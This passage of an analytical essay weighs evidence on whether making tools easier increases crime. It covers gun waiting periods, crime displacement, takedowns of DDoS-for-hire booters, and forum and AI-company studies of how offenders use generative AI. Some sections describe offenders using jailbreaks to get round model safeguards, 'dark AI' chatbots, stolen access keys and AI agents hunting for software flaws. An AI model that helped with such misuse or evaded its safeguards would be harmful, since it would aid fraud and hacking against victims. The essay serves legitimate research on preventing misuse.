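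Still, 17 per cent is a large fall for a delay of a few days that affects only new purchases. The estimate drops to about 12 per cent when the model lets each state follow its own long-run trend. A later analysis, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024), put the fall in gun homicides at only 1 per cent, with a range from a 13 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise. This range and the earlier one overlap for falls of about 5 to 13 per cent, which seems a more sensible guess than 17. *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), from the American research institute RAND, calls the evidence that waiting periods reduce homicides "moderate".

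Luca and colleagues were less sure about suicide. Their main models showed 7 to 11 per cent fewer gun suicides under waiting periods, but when they allowed each state its own trend, the effect shrank, in one model to almost nothing, and suicides by other methods rose. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) found a 12 per cent fall in gun suicides and no sign that people switched to other methods. *Do Gun‐Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (Arnold and Priestley, 2025) used county records from 1991 to 2019 and found falls of about 5 per cent in gun suicides and 2 per cent in all suicides.

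Arnold and Priestley also looked at how far each county was from a state without a waiting period. Counties within 50 miles of such a state had no statistically significant reduction in suicides, and the counties further away accounted for the overall effect. A delay seems to do little where people can avoid it with a drive of an hour or so.

Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour wait for handgun purchases in June 2015, and *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* (2026) estimates that handgun suicides were then about 30 per cent higher than they would have been without the repeal. The estimate comes from one state and is only just statistically significant. It also covers only handgun suicides, so it doesn't show how much total suicides rose.

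### The determined offender

The standard objection to such measures is that determined people will find another way. This objection is strongest against situational crime prevention, which tries to make a specific crime harder or riskier by changing the setting, not the offender's motives. If motives determine the amount of crime, blocking one opportunity should only move the crime somewhere else.

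Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures that had looked for displacement. The evaluations contained more than 570 separate checks, such as whether burglary had risen in the next neighbourhood. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, 26 per cent of the checks found signs of displacement, and 27 per cent found the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the places or targets that the measure covered. Criminologists call this fall diffusion of benefits, and think it happens because offenders overestimate how far a measure reaches.

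The 26 per cent is a share of checks, not of crimes, so it does not mean that a quarter of the prevented crimes happened elsewhere. Only 13 evaluations had the data to compare the amount of crime displaced to nearby areas with the reduction in crime, and in those the displacement was smaller on average. A later review of measures covering larger areas, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), also found that displacement was uncommon.

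These reviews probably miss some displacement. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, many of the evaluations had weak designs, and a few gave no data for what they reported. Nearly half of the checks were for crime moving to other places, and only 9 per cent were for new tactics. Offenders may also turn to crimes that rarely reach police records; the Center's example is internet fraud. The reviews are good evidence that displacement is usually partial, but they can't establish how large it is when an offender only has to change tools.

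Offenders also differ in how readily they switch. The Center expects more displacement from career criminals, people paying for an addiction and people who want money than from people who act on emotion. It also expects offenders to stay close to the places and methods they know. But offenders who want money don't always switch. After new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, researchers looked for increases in a range of other crimes and found none. A cheque fraudster may not know another way to make as much money for as little work.

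### Substitutes and repeat offenders online

Someone who wants to misuse AI usually has several tools to choose from, and alternatives online are a search away, not a 50-mile drive. A person who knows all of them faces only the effort of the easiest:

$$e = \min(e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n)$$

Suppose one tool takes ten minutes to misuse and another, equally good, takes fifteen. If a developer adds an hour to the first, an informed offender can switch to the second and spend only five more minutes. Making a tool easier to use can have as little effect. If a third tool drops from forty minutes to twenty, the informed offender still uses the ten-minute one. On this model, a redesign increases total misuse by informed offenders only if it makes a tool easier than everything they could already use, or better at the job.

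Many people don't know all the tools, and a change to the one they know has its full effect on them. Looking for another tool also takes effort, as Alexander's story about Chinese censorship illustrates, and may turn up tools that are worse or look like scams. So the British steering locks are probably the right comparison for an experienced offender, and the German helmet fines for someone who has a passing impulse and knows one app. Police takedowns of attack-for-hire services and the closure of a deepfake site are more direct tests of this, since the customers could look for a replacement online.

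A second difference is that one offender can do far more damage with software than with a stolen motorcycle. Suppose 990 casual offenders each cause one unit of harm and ten committed ones each cause a thousand, for a total of 10,990. An obstacle that stops 60 per cent of the casual offenders and none of the committed ones cuts the number of offenders by 59 per cent but the harm by only 5 per cent. An easier tool that attracts another thousand casual offenders doubles the total number of offenders but adds only 9 per cent to the harm. The studies of theft and homicide counted events of roughly similar severity, so their percentages would overstate how much an obstacle reduces harm where a few people cause most of it.

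Committed offenders may still do more harm when an act becomes easier. In the table above, the planned act took 40 hours, and saving ten minutes made almost no difference because the offender saved them only once. If those 40 hours were instead spent approaching 240 victims, with the same ten-minute step each time, removing the step would save nearly all of the work. The offender was never close to giving up, but could now approach many more people in the same week. A sign-up form or identity check that an offender passes once is therefore a weak obstacle to someone running a large fraud, while an obstacle that applies to every message or image could limit how much fraud they commit.

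## Attack tools for hire

A denial-of-service attack sends so much traffic to a website or home internet connection that the target stops working. Such attacks are more than twenty years old, and carrying one out used to require some technical skill. Now it takes a few dollars and an account with a booter, a website that sells these attacks.

Booters are part of cybercrime-as-a-service, a trade in which people with technical skill sell or rent tools to people without it. According to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), each stage in this trade's growth sharply lowered the skill and money customers needed. A subscription with unlimited attacks costs about $20 a month, and many operators help customers through a chat channel. When police took sites down in 2022, some operators gave customers extra days to make up for the interruption. Some booters resell the capacity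 of larger ones, so even a seller may not need attack equipment.

Purchased attacks work, though they can be weaker than advertised. For *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues bought attacks from four booters and aimed them at their own equipment. The cheaper plans, at $8 to $20, produced floods of up to 7 gigabits a second, more than earlier researchers had recorded. A premium plan at $179 peaked at about 20 gigabits a second, roughly a quarter of what the seller had promised.

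Booters opened an existing kind of attack to people who could not have carried it out themselves. Most customers seem to be unskilled. They include teenagers disrupting school exams and gamers knocking opponents offline. Vu and colleagues found that only about 2 per cent of visits to seized booter sites came through a public proxy, which hides the visitor's address, and none came through Tor, a network built for anonymity. By contrast, over 60 per cent of transactions on a service that mixes bitcoins to hide their origin came through anonymous connections.

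If effort matters, attacks should have become more common once booters appeared. But the main records of attacks begin in 2014, when booters were already in business, so researchers have instead studied what happened when police closed them. Police have done this several times, and each closure should make an attack harder to buy.

### Closures from 2016 to 2018

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used decoy servers to count attacks. Booters often relay their traffic through other people's badly configured servers, and the decoys pose as these servers and record the intended victims. The researchers estimated how many attacks to expect each week from the long-term trend and the time of year, then looked for periods when the count fell well below that. They found five such periods, each roughly coinciding with a police action, a court case or the closure of a marketplace.

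The longest fall in attacks came after HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter section in October 2016. Attacks were 30 per cent below the expected level for 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests, and attacks were 32 per cent below the expected level for 10 weeks. After police seized Webstresser, then the biggest booter, in April 2018, attacks were down 21 per cent for three weeks.

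Of these, the forum's decision comes closest to adding only friction, because the booters stayed open and customers lost only the place where they found and compared them. But friction may not explain the whole fall, because in the sixth week police in 13 countries took part in an operation against booter customers that led to 34 arrests. Collier and colleagues also picked out the falls first and then looked for events to explain them, which makes coincidental matches likely because the period contained about a dozen candidates. The falls themselves seem real, because the attack counts that booters publish on their own sites dropped at the same times and for as long.

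Kopp and colleagues found less encouraging results when they studied the December 2018 seizures using traffic records from an internet exchange and two internet providers. Traffic to the servers that booters misuse fell sharply, by more than three-quarters for one type of server. But neither the traffic reaching victims nor the number of systems under attack fell significantly. Within three days, one seized booter had a busy new address where customers' old logins still worked.

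Collier and colleagues suggest that this study found a smaller effect because it covered only four months and so could not adjust for seasonal changes. It isn't clear which way that would bias the result, because attacks tend to rise during school holidays but, as Vu and colleagues note, often dip around Christmas. The two teams also counted different things. When Kopp and colleagues counted systems under attack, they included only floods above one gigabit a second. That excluded most of the targets in their data, so they could have missed a fall in small attacks on home connections.

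Another way to add friction is to make payment harder. When PayPal closed booters' accounts, customers of one booter, vDOS, could still pay in Bitcoin. Only 11 per cent of those who had paid through PayPal did so, according to research cited by Collier and colleagues. This looks like a large response to friction, but the figure covers a single booter. Some of the other 89 per cent may have switched to another seller, and some would have stopped buying anyway.

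### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains from 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized another 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December. The campaign tried to frighten customers as well as inconvenience them. Police arrested seven people around the time of the first seizures, and Britain's National Crime Agency ran fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who signed up.

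Vu and colleagues used four records of attacks from July 2021 to June 2023. Two come from networks of decoy servers called Hopscotch and AmpPot. The third consists of 33 million alerts from customers of Netscout, a company that sells protection against these attacks. The fourth is the running totals that 207 booters displayed on their websites, which the researchers copied every Monday. The seized domains also sent visitors to a page that the researchers hosted, so they could count how many people still visited.

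They analysed the attack counts as an interrupted time series, which compares the weeks after an event with what the earlier trend and the time of year would predict. In simplified form, the model is:

$$\ln(\text{expected attacks in week } t) = a + b\,t + s_t + \delta D_t$$

Here $a$ is a starting level, $b$ the trend, $s_t$ the usual effect of that month, and $D_t$ is 1 in the weeks when the event might matter and 0 in all others. The event's effect is $\delta$. A value of −0.5 means 39 per cent fewer attacks than expected, because $e^{-0.5}$ is about 0.61. Vu and colleagues sum up the first fall as 20 to 40 per cent. Converting their coefficients in this way gives a wider spread, with 95 per cent ranges in brackets:

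| Record | After December 2022 | After May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | −39% (−62 to −3) | +27% (−27 to +121) |
| AmpPot decoys | −43% (−63 to −13) | −33% (−58 to +9) |
| Netscout, UDP floods | −16% (−26 to −4) | +3% (−10 to +17) |
| Netscout, TCP floods | −1% (−8 to +6) | +3% (−4 to +11) |
| Booters' own counters | −13% (−20 to −5) | 0% (−9 to +9) |

UDP and TCP are two ways of sending data over the internet, and researchers commonly attribute UDP floods to booters. Both decoy networks record only UDP floods. After the first wave, attacks fell in all four records, but TCP floods hardly changed. The fall lasted at most about six weeks.

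Christmas may explain part of the fall in attacks after the seizures. A year earlier, with no seizures, the same model gives a 37 per cent fall in the Hopscotch data and an 18 per cent fall in Netscout's UDP floods, both about as large as the falls after the seizures. The other two records show no clear fall that year. With only two Christmases in the data, it is hard to know how attacks normally change at that time of year, and Vu and colleagues accept that their estimate may be an upper limit on the seizures' effect.

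The second wave had no clear effect. The decoy data are too noisy to rule out a substantial fall, but Netscout's alerts and the booters' counters make a fall of much more than 10 per cent unlikely. All 11 booters came back, typically within two days. After the first wave, only 25 of the 48 returned, half of them within 19 hours. Vu and colleagues suggest that seizures may drive out only the less committed operators. If so, a second wave would find few of them left to drive out.

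After the first wave, the replacement sites had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the originals, although most had nearly the same name. That is a large drop for an obstacle as small as a changed web address, but fear of the police probably kept some people away too. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves.

Police have continued these takedowns. Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* reports that in April 2026 an operation by 21 countries took down 53 domains, made four arrests and sent more than 75,000 warnings to customers. These figures count police activity, and no study seems to have measured what happened to attacks afterwards. Police still found 53 domains to seize, which suggests that the earlier rounds had not ended the supply of attack tools.

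### Did customers give up or switch?

A six-week fall in attacks has two possible explanations. Perhaps a working booter was harder to find for about six weeks, and some people did without until buying was easy again. In that case, friction reduced attacks for as long as it lasted, and making a tool permanently easier to use should cause permanently more attacks. Or perhaps customers wanted attacks just as much and needed a few weeks to find another supplier. In that case, attacks made with an easier tool would mostly replace attacks made with other tools.

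Some of the evidence suggests that people stopped buying attacks when their booter closed, rather than switching to another. If customers had switched, the two large survivors should have gained from the first wave, but they kept growing at about their earlier rate. The recovery came from small new booters. Of the visitors who reached the seized sites, 75 per cent tried only one of them, so many customers may not have known where else to go. This is weak evidence, because Vu and colleagues could not see visits to booters that were still open, and they counted internet addresses, which do not correspond exactly to people.

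Earlier closures look more like cases where users switched to another service. After the seizures of December 2018, one surviving booter had about 60 per cent of the market. HackForums still bans the sale of booters, but attacks recovered after 13 weeks, and sellers now promote their services in scattered chat channels. When an obstacle stays in place but its effect fades, people have probably found a way round it.

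Customer records could settle much of this. In the 2026 operation, police obtained databases with more than three million accounts. Researchers could match email or payment addresses across booters to find out what share of a closed booter's customers bought attacks elsewhere, how soon, and how many attacks they bought. They could also record each week how long a novice takes to find a working booter. If attacks recovered only as that time fell, friction would be the better explanation. If attacks later stayed above the expected level long enough to make up for the missing ones, that would mean customers had merely waited. The Hopscotch count passed its earlier level in February 2023, but ordinary growth could explain that.

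Even perfect records of closures would mostly cover existing customers, who already know how to buy attacks. An easier tool might matter more to people who have never bought one, and police advertising provides better evidence about them. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency spent only a few thousand pounds on Google adverts that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters, warning them that attacks are illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, with both series scaled to start at 100. Between 2017 and the period of the adverts, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 to about zero, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attacks on British targets began to grow again a few months after the adverts stopped.

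Collier and colleagues infer that the adverts kept new customers out, and that new customers had been driving the growth. This is plausible, but it rests on one comparison between two countries and on the assumption that British attackers mostly choose British victims. According to Vu and colleagues, similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. The adverts raised the perceived risk of buying an attack but left the effort unchanged. Their apparent effect suggests that many would-be customers were close to the threshold, so a small increase in either risk or effort might have stopped them.

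### Attacks that do not pay

Some feasible, even simple, attacks hardly ever happen. Florêncio and Herley (2011) point out in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that most people ignore most security advice. In one survey, 90 per cent reused passwords across accounts, yet fewer than 5 per cent of users have an account hijacked in a year. If attackers exploited every weakness, far more accounts would be hijacked.

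Their answer is that an attacker who works on a large scale has to make a profit on average. In simplified form, the profit from approaching $N$ people is:

$$(1-f)\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,g_i \;-\; C(N)$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that person $i$ falls for the attack, $g_i$ is what the attacker would gain, $f$ is the chance that a bank or other service blocks the fraud, and $C(N)$ is the cost of approaching everyone. Some people use their dog's name as a password, so an attacker who knows the name will occasionally get into a bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth. People with weak passwords are safe from this attack as long as there are too few of them for the stolen money to cover the cost of trying everyone.

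Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that cost is the main limit on attackers, including the cost of finding victims and of turning access into money. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even, the attacker must find some visible trait that is 500 times more common among good targets than among everyone else. Turning access into money is also hard, because banks can reverse most transfers. Thieves with stolen passwords therefore need "mules", who receive the money and send it on by a route that nobody can reverse. Each mule can make only one or two transfers, and Herley argues that the shortage of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. If so, a tool that made passwords ten times easier to steal would add little harm.

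*Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (USENIX, 2018) reports that the top 10 per cent of software vulnerabilities accounted for 90 per cent of attacks on a million internet users, which is consistent with attackers being selective. The other flaws may still have been profitable to exploit, since an attacker with one reliable way in has little reason to look for another.

The same reasoning suggests that greater ease could do the most damage in attacks that need work on each victim. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, distinguishes these from attacks that take almost the same effort however many people they reach, such as mass spam. Attackers who must research each victim reach far fewer people and have to pick unusually valuable ones. Software that did the research would remove much of that limit, which is one reason to watch how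 criminals use generative AI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tailored fraud takes $2 of work per target and that one target in 1,000 loses $500 to the attacker. The attacker takes in an average of 50 cents per target, which is less than the work costs. Halving the cost to $1 would cause no extra attacks, because the fraud would still lose money. Cutting it to 40 cents would make the fraud profitable against everyone on the list. Assuming a constant effort elasticity would miss this threshold, because it implies that every saving leads to some extra attacks. Real attackers differ in skill and costs, so the total would rise less abruptly. Even so, a run of improvements with no visible effect would be poor evidence that the next one is harmless.

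All of this assumes that attackers want money. Florêncio and Herley leave out revenge, jealousy, curiosity and the desire for fame, which motivate many of the people who use booters. A booter's operator has to make a profit, but his customer may be a teenager who just wants to win a game. The teenager doesn't need a mule, and he doesn't have to search a large population for a victim because he already knows whom he wants to knock offline. The attack is nearly all of his work, so making it easier removes a much larger share of his effort than of a bank thief's.

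## How offenders have taken up generative AI

Booters made one kind of attack easy to buy years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Generative AI could make many kinds of crime easier, because a single chatbot can debug malware, translate a romance scammer's messages and write the text for a fake shop. It is hard to tell how much offenders have used it. Researchers can read the forums where some offenders talk, and AI companies can search their own customers' accounts. The police mostly hear from victims, who often can't tell whether AI was involved.

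### How new tools spread

New products usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential users remain. The sociologist Everett Rogers, who popularized this curve in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), named five attributes that affect how fast people adopt something: its advantage over what they already use, its fit with their habits and values, how complicated it is, how easily they can try it, and how visible its results are to others. Ease of use covers only how complicated a product is and part of how easily people can try it. An easy tool can therefore spread slowly if the old way of doing things was also easy.

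In 1969 Frank Bass, who studied marketing, put the curve into an equation with two parameters:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p + qF)(1 - F)$$

Here $F$ is the share of eventual users who have adopted the product by time $t$, $p$ is the rate at which people adopt it independently, for example after seeing an advert, and $q$ is the influence of people who already use it. For consumer products, $p$ is typically about 0.03 a year and $q$ about 0.38 a year. At these values, 4 per cent of eventual users adopt in the first year, a third within five years and 81 per cent within ten.

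If a redesign doubled $p$, 7 per cent would adopt in the first year, but the share who had adopted after ten years would rise only to 92 per cent. Early use would nearly double, mainly because people who would have adopted the product anyway would do so sooner. The equation treats the eventual number of users as fixed. An easier tool would cause a lasting increase in misuse only if it raised that number or led each offender to misuse it more.

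Offenders may try a tool long before they rely on it. A fraudster may test a chatbot the day it is released but take a year or more to fit it into his work.

### Cybercrime as a start-up

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) analyses cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship and describes six factors that determine whether a new crime gets started and how far it grows. The last column of this table applies that account to AI.

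| Stage | Meaning | Would easier AI help the offender? |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Infrastructure that makes the crime possible | Rarely, since most of it already exists |
| Barriers to entry | Skills or resources that newcomers lack | Yes, if they lack skill or time |
| Scaling | Ways to go from a few crimes to thousands | Yes, by automating routine work |
| Bottlenecks | Whatever stops the crime from growing | Only if the bottleneck is labour |
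| Defenders | Reasons why they fail to stop the crime | Unclear, because defenders can use AI too |
| Saturation | Limits such as competition for the same victims | No, and it may bring the limit closer |

Criminals can't raise venture capital, so they have to pay for experiments out of their profits. A summary on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper compares this to running a tech start-up with the finances of an ice-cream stall. This lack of outside funding is one reason to expect a long delay between the release of a new technology and its routine use in crime.

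### What offenders say on forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting AI to write a program from plain-language instructions). The search found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. The researchers read 3,203 of these, including 600 sampled at random, half of them spread across topics. A language model had picked out the other 2,603 as relevant to AI coding.

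Researchers found little sign that AI had helped beginners get into cybercrime. Beginners could already buy or download ready-made scripts, which took less effort than getting a chatbot to write a program and then working out why it failed. Forum users said you needed to understand code to ask the AI for the right thing and to spot its mistakes. Skilled users saved time, but mostly on ordinary programming, and often in their legitimate jobs. Many newcomers also wanted the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, and chatbots didn't meet that need well.

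Users showed plenty of interest in "dark AI" (chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers advertise as having no safety restrictions) and kept asking for free access. But Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone used these products successfully. The apparent developers of one admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot. They said anyone could do as well or better with ChatGPT and a well-known jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards.

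Jailbreaks became harder to find after late 2024, and those that worked usually lasted a few days or a week. Users could instead run models on their own computers, but these were slower and much less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a determined person can get past safeguards, but that having to do so repeatedly makes it hard to build a large operation that depends on jailbreaks. This is plausible. They see the clearest benefit in limiting harassment, including sexualised images. It is difficult to say how much safeguards limited hacking, because beginners got little out of unrestricted models either.

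AI caught on more in schemes that earn very little per attempt, such as spam blogs, mass-produced e-books, social media bots and some romance scams. The people running these schemes already relied on automation, because a page that earns a few cents has to cost almost nothing to make. Even so, users described spending hours on editing and on disguising automated accounts to avoid platform bans.

Content became easier to produce, but the markets for it also became saturated. Spam bloggers complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and responded by producing more pages. Romance scammers thought that some potential victims had moved to chatbots for company and that others had become wary of automated messages. One forum user advised a seller of sexual chats to advertise that customers would be talking to a real woman, and to charge extra for it.

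Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of AI agents that run booters, manage networks of infected computers or move stolen money. They argue that if such tools worked well, somebody would be selling them or writing guides. This is reasonable, since sellers have to advertise, but a lack of discussion could also mean that a method has been widely adopted. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, and the researchers think this may be because the methods had started to work and people no longer needed to discuss them.

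Open forums also leave out many of the most serious offenders. Lusthaus (2025) describes cybercriminal groups that are organised much like firms, including DarkSide and REvil, which carried out the ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Kaseya in 2021. Groups like these have little reason to discuss their methods on forums that anyone can join. Forums are better evidence about beginners, who come to them for help.

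### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, bringing the collection to 175,290 matching threads. From January, large numbers of forum users took up Claude for coding, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. They mostly used it for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, and to a lesser extent used agents for dull administrative work. This changed the earlier finding about use, but not the one about skill. Beginners complained that they could not get anything useful out of the tools, and more people reported that AI-written projects had become hard to maintain.

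The evidence for this later period is weaker. The researchers read 575 threads, 548 of them selected by a language model. They had found in the earlier data that this kind of selection greatly exaggerated how much forum users talked about AI coding. Complaints from beginners are also a biased sample, because beginners whose programs work have less reason to post.

Some users finished a program with AI's help and then found they couldn't make money from it. Others reported falling prices for software work. If every seller gets the same tool, competition can turn the time saved into lower prices instead of higher profits. Lower prices hurt criminals who write software but may help those who buy it.

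### Fraud discussions on Dread

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied Dread, a large discussion forum on the Tor network. They collected 373,024 posts and comments written between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine communities concerned with fraud, and searched them for 32 AI-related expressions. They also assigned each community to one of six steps in committing a fraud. These steps differ from Anderson and colleagues' stages, which describe how a new type of crime grows.

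| Step in the fraud | Posts and comments | Mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical tools (hacking) | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Getting stolen data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Sharing techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forging identities | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Carrying out the fraud | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering the money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

AI came up in only 0.30 per cent of posts and comments, and the hacking community accounted for 62 per cent of those mentions. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI enters the fraud trade through the early steps, where people exchange knowledge, and barely reaches the later ones. But their counts show only that people mention AI noticeably less often in the last two steps. Without the hacking community, AI comes up at nearly the same rate in the early steps (0.14 per cent of posts and comments) as in the later ones (0.11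 per cent), and forgers of identity documents mention it about as often as people discussing fraud techniques.

AI first came up in the community about banks 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in the one about laundering after 27 months. Sundriyal and colleagues offer these delays as a preliminary estimate of how much warning investigators might get before a new technique reaches the later steps. But there were only three mentions in the first community and five in the second. All five laundering mentions were comments on other people's posts, so they could come from a single conversation. The study also counts only what people wrote about AI, and a fraudster who uses ChatGPT to polish a letter to a bank has no particular reason to mention it.

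Posts about laundering had the highest median number of comments, at four, compared with three for posts about the early steps and two for posts about the other late steps. The researchers consider one possible explanation, that each case needs its own solution depending on where the money comes from and where it has to go. If so, getting the money out is still difficult for reasons that writing messages faster would not remove. The researchers also suggest that members of a small community may be more inclined to answer each other.

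### What AI companies see

AI companies can see some of the professional groups that forum studies miss. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It is far more worrying than the forum studies, concluding that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored hackers and individuals.

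A French-speaking activist working alone attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and copied about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly 50 organisations included two undergraduates and kept AI agents searching for software flaws while its members were away.

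These cases partly fit what forum users say. The students were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company, so AI was helping people who already had some skill to do more. Anthropic stresses that, until recently, similar campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. That is a large saving of labour, but it doesn't show that someone with no relevant knowledge could have done the same. The activist's case is harder to classify, because he used AI to help build his tools and it is not clear what he could have built without it.

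Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". They show what some offenders can now do, but not how many are doing it. Only one case, which involved illicit copying of a model, concerned any of the company's most capable models, so the cases may understate what offenders could do with better access.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33 per cent in the first half of this period to 56 per cent in the second. The researchers accept that better detection may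 explain part of the rise.

Skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, or about 8 per cent of the variation). Guru and colleagues also report that more people of low and middling skill were using AI during live break-ins, not just to prepare for them. This is the strongest evidence against the forum study's conclusion about skill. However, the score measures assessed risk, not completed crimes, and Claude itself graded the users' skill from what they typed. The sample also includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse, which may exclude beginners who asked for something once and gave up.

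Among the banned accounts studied, people who used only the chat window, only the programmers' interface or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk scores. An easier interface may therefore make little difference to how dangerous each offender is. It could still attract more offenders, but a sample of banned accounts can't show whether it does. About 80 per cent of the accounts had used Claude Code, but the sample probably over-represents its users because a coding agent leaves a detailed record of what it did.

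OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police. Its members used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate messages and forge documents. They also used it for office work, such as recording workers' debts and fines. Some conversations suggested that workers were there against their will. The network may have contacted hundreds of targets, but OpenAI could not establish how much money they lost.

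Scam networks of this kind existed before ChatGPT, and AI seems to have sped up their existing work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found more generally that offenders were adding AI to their old methods instead of designing new ones around it. Some have since gone further. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia that used both an automated chatbot and messages that staff generated by prompting a model by hand.

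Each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network after a tip from WhatsApp, where the network held some of its conversations with victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models for different parts of the work. If one company records less misuse, offenders may therefore have moved elsewhere rather than stopped.

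### What fraud victims report

Official fraud figures come closer to measuring harm. In its figures for 2025, the FBI's complaint centre counted AI-related cases separately for the first time. According to PPC Land, 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

The average loss in these cases was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Investment scams tend to cause large losses with or without AI, so the higher average does not show that AI makes a given fraud more damaging.

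Total losses rose by 26 per cent in 2025, or about $4.3 billion. AI would explain only about a fifth of that rise even if it had caused all of the AI-related losses and there had been none the year before. But iTnews notes that the FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low. Victims might notice a fake video, but they can't easily tell that a chatbot wrote an email. In a brochure, IC3, the complaint centre, puts losses from business email compromise at $3 billion. In these frauds someone typically poses as a colleague or supplier, and AI could have written many of the messages without anyone reporting it.

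Counting complaints that refer to AI could also overstate how much fraud AI causes. A complaint can refer to AI because the scammer was selling a fake AI investment, and a fraud that did use AI might have succeeded without it. Separate figures for AI-related fraud cover only one year, so nobody can yet compare its trend with the trend in other fraud.

### What offenders were short of

The effect of easier AI depends on what was limiting the offender before, which economists call the binding constraint. For a romance scam, a simple version is:

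$$\text{frauds} = \min(\text{conversations} \times \text{share who pay},\ \text{payments the gang can launder})$$

A hypothetical gang has enough staff to manage 500 conversations a month and can launder 20 payments. One target in 100 pays, so the gang completes five frauds a month, limited by staff time. If AI let the same staff manage 5,000 conversations, 50 targets would pay, but the gang could launder only 20 of the payments. Frauds would rise fourfold, and a better chatbot would add nothing until the gang found another way to move money. If rival gangs also used AI and targets became so suspicious that only one in 500 paid, the 5,000 conversations would produce ten frauds.

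This helps explain why AI has mattered more to some offenders than to others. Spam bloggers and scam networks needed huge amounts of text, so making text easier to produce let them do more until their audiences stopped responding. The intruders in Anthropic's cases knew roughly what they wanted to do but lacked the time or staff. The effort of writing malware mostly didn't hold back beginners on the forums, because they could download it.

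The need to win people's trust can also limit offenders, but AI sometimes weakens that limit. One romance scammer in Hughes and colleagues' data said that cloning a voice in real time had helped people trust him, although some still asked for a photograph or a video call. A convincing live voice is a new capability for most offenders, so this case is better evidence of the effects of more capable AI than of easier AI.

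Some offenders are now limited by how much access to AI they can get. Forum users trade accounts and complain about reaching their usage limits. Anthropic found groups stealing its customers' access keys to sell them and to run attacks at the customers' expense. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. People who will steal to get more AI already have a use for it, so a lower price or a simpler sign-up would probably lead them to attempt more.

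## One-click image abuse on X and the closure of a deepfake site

If easier AI tools increase misuse anywhere, they should increase sexual image abuse, because a tool that makes a fake nude of a real person and posts it publicly does nearly all of the offender's work. A fraudster who uses AI still has to win someone's trust and move the money. Two events in 2025 provide a rough test. In May, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes closed, which should have made such images harder to find and share. At the end of the year, making and posting them on the social network X became very easy.

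### Undressing apps before Grok

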